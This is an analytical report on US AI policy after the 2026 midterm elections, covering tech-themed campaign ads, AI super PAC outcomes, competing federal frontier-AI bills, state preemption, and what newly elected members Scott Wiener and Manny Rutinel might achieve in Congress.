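Campaigns test their messages before they pay to broadcast them, so the subjects of their ads are a clue to what they think voters want to hear. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, found ads on what it calls "tech accountability" in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) covers ads that ran between July 1 and October 30. Researchers searched Google's and Meta's public ad libraries and the captions of television and radio broadcasts, then checked each match. They could not search streaming television, so they probably missed some races.

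Press reports, including the Semafor article that Merchant quotes, said that Democrats ran such ads in more than 130 races. The study's detailed count is 125 races for Democrats and 28 for Republicans. The two counts add up to more than 136 because both parties ran such ads in some races.

The study's search terms were broader than its title, which suggests that the ads were about AI. They included "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety" and "kids online". An ad accusing an opponent of taking money from Mark Zuckerberg would count, and so would one about protecting children on social media. The listed terms do not include AI regulation, preemption or any state law. Most of the ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A race counted even if tech came up in only one of a campaign's ads.

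Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns could not have reached the same conclusion by accident, since they pay for careful polling first. Their agreement is good evidence that Democratic strategists thought attacking technology companies was safe and probably useful, but weaker evidence that the attacks worked. *Reason* cites an analysis in which Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the election, strategists in both parties told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly.

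That comparison isn't decisive either. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats gained little by mentioning them. The choice of races could also explain the result, since tech ads appeared in 86% of the closest Senate races, where candidates win by less than they do in safe ones. Testing whether the ads worked would require comparing Democrats who ran them with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

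### How each side explained the results

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. This is a fair description of how the industry's spending turned out, because Leading the Future's candidates lost the close races that mattered most to the group. But if voters were rejecting the industry's position on regulation, it is unclear why four of the five Republicans on Public First's side also lost. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, also said, "We showed our might," but the group lost the Bores race, the clearest test of its strength, despite outspending its rival by almost two to one.

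In a statement that Gage quotes from Politico, Leading the Future promised to keep working over several elections and said that 2028 would show "who actually cares". The group has a point if it means that a Democratic landslide year was a bad time to judge a network whose closest races depended on Republicans. But the results don't support the view that voters want lighter regulation. Leading the Future's most expensive general-election loss was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews had attacked Graham as "Data Center Darline". In New York, Bores lost, but the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

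Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, counts AI itself among the election's biggest losers, along with data centers and the industry's richest men. The ballot measure results support his claim about data centers. His claim about AI in general assumes that people who rejected data centers were also rejecting AI, though some of them presumably use chatbots.

Reason regrets the result but reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political position, which makes its view of data centers more credible. It also conceded that no single issue could explain such a lopsided election, because Trump and the Republicans were unpopular on almost everything.

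The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more cautious. Its *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) treats AI's role in the election, the ballot questions and voters' decisions, and the effect on policy as three separate matters. The effect on policy does not depend on what voters meant. If members of Congress believe that Rutinel and Wiener won because they had regulated AI, or that Bores lost because of it, they may act on that belief even though the votes can't confirm it.

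## What can the winners do about AI law in Congress?

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel take office in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. The leading AI bills no longer override stronger state laws, so the debate over preemption already favors both winners. Passing a strong federal law will be much harder because it would need Republican votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

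### From the moratorium to the December bills

In 2025, House Republicans put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate removed the ban. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to look for ways to pressure the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and an agency can override one only if Congress has given it that power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has used this argument to contest every federal preemption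 move since the order. Still, the pressure may have had some effect. Colorado's legislature weakened its AI act within weeks of the Justice Department's move to join xAI's lawsuit, although the act was also due to take effect soon.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have had auditors examine the largest AI developers twice a year in exchange for removing the states' power over AI development for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering state laws "related to AI development". Based on that description, the draft would have suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not most of Colorado's law, which is mainly about the use of AI.

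Critics disliked both what the states would lose under the draft and what the public would get in return. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five cosponsors. Baeza Garcia explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that it was drawn from the larger draft. The bill would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

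In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other supporters of state laws wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal minimum standards that would let states add stricter rules. The groups, which ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, warned against giving up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

By early December, the main bills in Congress had adopted that approach to state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three preempts stronger state laws, which the article called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

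The shift may have made a deal with Republicans harder. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. A uniform national standard was one of the main purposes of his bill, but he may also have other objections. If Democrats refuse to preempt any state laws, they cannot offer the concession that Republicans and much of the industry want most.

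### What the three bills would do

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and how much a company must prove before releasing one.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; Republican Celeste Maloy |
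| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

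Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It is also the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, or limit the inputs to developing them, presumably including computing power. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

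Each of these bills would give the federal government a power over frontier models that California does not have under SB 53. If Congress passed one, SB 53 would survive, but large developers would have more to fear from the federal regulator than from California. Colorado's law would matter as much as before, because a job applicant rejected by a retailer's software would not learn why from a federal evaluation of a frontier model. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, likewise expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the midterms, even if a federal standard is adopted.

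Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again, and Wiener and Rutinel can then cosponsor them from the start.

### What Wiener says he will seek

Wiener set out his plans in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* just after the election. According to Newsroom America, he would like a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats form one. He also wants a powerful federal regulator and pointed to a proposal for one by Rep. Ro Khanna. His other goals are testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch.

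A kill switch lets a developer shut down its own AI system. SB 1047 would have required one, but SB 53 does not. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Wiener could cosponsor the bill when they reintroduce it, which would be much easier than writing his own.

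Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, proposes to build on SB 53 by making companies publish their complete model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted parts. It also proposes reviving the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, to advise every federal agency on AI.

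On December 3, Wiener went further, telling an Axios event that Congress should take "very strong action" on AI in its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He called for a block on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, at least until strong safeguards exist. He also wanted lawmakers to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, leaving more for consumer products and safety research.

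Wiener had explained part of his urgency in the November interview, when he called a new report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "very concerning". Many people had read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already achieved recursive self-improvement.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Wiener now wants, but it would only allow the regulator to impose such limits, whereas he wants Congress to impose them. A cap would also be hard to enforce, because companies can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. A regulator would need to know a great deal about what happens inside each company.

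The proposals bear on the charge that Anthropic's money bought Wiener, because a cap on computing power for research would restrict Anthropic along with its competitors. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and linked to criticism from Alex Bores, whom the Anthropic-funded network had supported. On federal law, at least, both men have taken positions that Anthropic's draft does not support. But making a demand at a conference is easier than voting against a donor's interests, which Wiener has not yet had to do.

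### How firmly does Wiener oppose preemption?

Wiener has repeatedly attacked federal preemption. In February he criticized a "ham handed" approach to it, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). But in May he told Mission Local that "in an ideal world" the country would have federal AI standards. His platform promises to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't".

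These statements leave open what he would do if Washington did act. He opposes "broad" preemption, so he might still accept a narrow version. Suppose Republicans offered to support a strong federal regulator if Congress overrode state laws on frontier models but kept those on hiring, lending and children. Wiener would have to decide whether to give up SB 53 for a federal law that gave regulators more power over the same companies.

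A federal regulator that could block a dangerous release would protect Californians better than a state law based on disclosure. But a future president could appoint a regulator who did very little, and if federal law overrode state laws, the states could not step in unless Congress changed it. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that risk, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

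### What Rutinel is likely to do

Rutinel's plans are less clear. During the campaign he promised to stand up to AI companies but named no policy, and any federal plan he has offered since the election has drawn much less attention than Wiener's. He may pursue protections for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, which he proposed in a 2025 Colorado bill. Wiener also wants these protections, so the two could easily work together on them.

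His record is less useful for predicting his position on preemption. He sponsored the Colorado AI Act and then cosponsored its weaker replacement, which suggests that he will accept a compromise, but it is unclear on what terms. A federal law limited to frontier models would leave Colorado's law mostly intact, so it would undo less of his work than of Wiener's.

Rutinel also has to win a competitive district again in 2028, and he may prefer to spend his first term on living costs and health care. He could still vote for strong AI rules without making them a priority.

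### What a first-term member can do

Wiener wrote SB 53, but "he's a freshman", as Pho put it, and party leaders and senior members decide most of what happens in the House. A committee of senior Democrats recommends committee assignments, and committee chairs choose which bills get a hearing.

Rutinel wanted a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. First-term members often don't get one, but Gabe Evans sat on it in his first term. Parties sometimes give good committee assignments to members from competitive districts to help them win reelection. Wiener's district is safe, so Democrats have no such reason to favor him, and he would have to rely on his experience.

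A select committee on AI might suit him better, since nobody would have seniority on it. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one with members from both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research. But Congress would first have to create it, and party leaders would pick the members. Select committees usually hold hearings and make recommendations, but cannot send a bill to the floor unless Congress gives them that power.

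Members can also join a caucus, an informal group of lawmakers who share an interest. Newsweek reported on a new AI caucus in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. A caucus can't pass or block a bill, but it may help two newcomers find Republican cosponsors.

A bill that clears committee may never get a vote in the full House. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The majority's leaders control the schedule. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but this seldom works because it requires members of the majority to defy their own leaders.

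Wiener's and Rutinel's votes will also rarely decide anything alone. The House passed the 2025 moratorium by a single vote, but Democrats gained enough seats in 2026 to pass most bills even if two of their members defect.

The winners can have more influence over details. Wiener has already negotiated over thresholds, penalties and the definition of a catastrophic risk, and members who have never written such a law may ask for his help. Congress can also investigate AI companies without Trump's agreement. In December, members of both parties harshly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of its chips to China. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and first-term members will be able to question witnesses if they sit on the relevant committee.

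### The Senate and the president

Gaining seven Senate seats would bring Democrats from 47 to 54, so they would still need six Republican votes to reach 60. They could pass a budget bill without those votes, but Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that mainly affect taxes and spending, so testing requirements for AI models would probably not qualify.

Republican support is limited. Maloy is the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act. The Lieu–Moran bill also has a Republican sponsor. A short bill with one clear requirement may attract more Republicans than one that creates a regulator.

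Trump can then veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto will push Democrats toward lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Wiener is only "cautiously optimistic", partly because Trump has called the risk of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

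Trump might not veto the bills, because his administration already does some of what they propose. Hashim and colleagues reported that its AI task force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. Trump might sign a bill that wrote these practices into law, especially if it also limited state laws.

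Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If Congress met Wiener's 100-day target in April 2027, those parts would start in October 2028, three months before Trump's term ends. His appointees would write most of the rules. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, and they would also decide whether to use it. The 100-day target is ambitious, since Wiener needed about 19 months to get from introducing SB 1047 to a signature on SB 53, in a state his party controlled.

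Blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A law that overrode state AI rules would have to pass a House run by Democrats, who rejected a three-year version within hours. The danger for supporters of state laws is that Democratic leaders might accept preemption in exchange for Trump's signature. Wiener and Rutinel could speak and vote against such a deal, but they could not stop it if most Democrats and Republicans wanted it.

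### Did the attack on Bores deter other legislators?

Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, so state legislators knew about the threat throughout their 2026 sessions. During those sessions, New York weakened the RAISE Act and Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder law. Fear of super PACs could have contributed, but Governor Hochul's deal with New York's legislators and the lawsuit in Colorado are better explanations. New York's legislature still passed its data center moratorium in early June, when spending on the fight over Bores was at its peak.

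It is too soon to know whether his defeat on June 23 changed what legislators do. Most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by the end of June, so most bills that legislators write with his defeat in mind won't appear until January 2027 or later. Even then, a count of AI bills could mislead, since legislators might introduce fewer because they expect Congress to act, or more because the AI incidents of 2026 alarmed them. A better test would be whether legislators who plan to run for Congress sponsor fewer frontier AI bills than colleagues who don't.

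Members of Congress kept writing AI bills after the attack, which Bores's strategist thought was meant to frighten them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, and the bills of early December were stronger. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed AI safeguards in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Even if she is wrong about voters, her article shows that at least one leading sponsor thinks the issue helps her party. Other members may have decided to stay quiet, and they would be much harder to identify.

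State legislators may have more to fear from spending in their own elections than from what happened to Bores. AI super PACs were already active in state elections in 2026, and a sum that has little effect in a Manhattan congressional race can pay for most of the advertising in a state legislative race. Even a legislator with no plans to run for Congress could reasonably worry about those groups.
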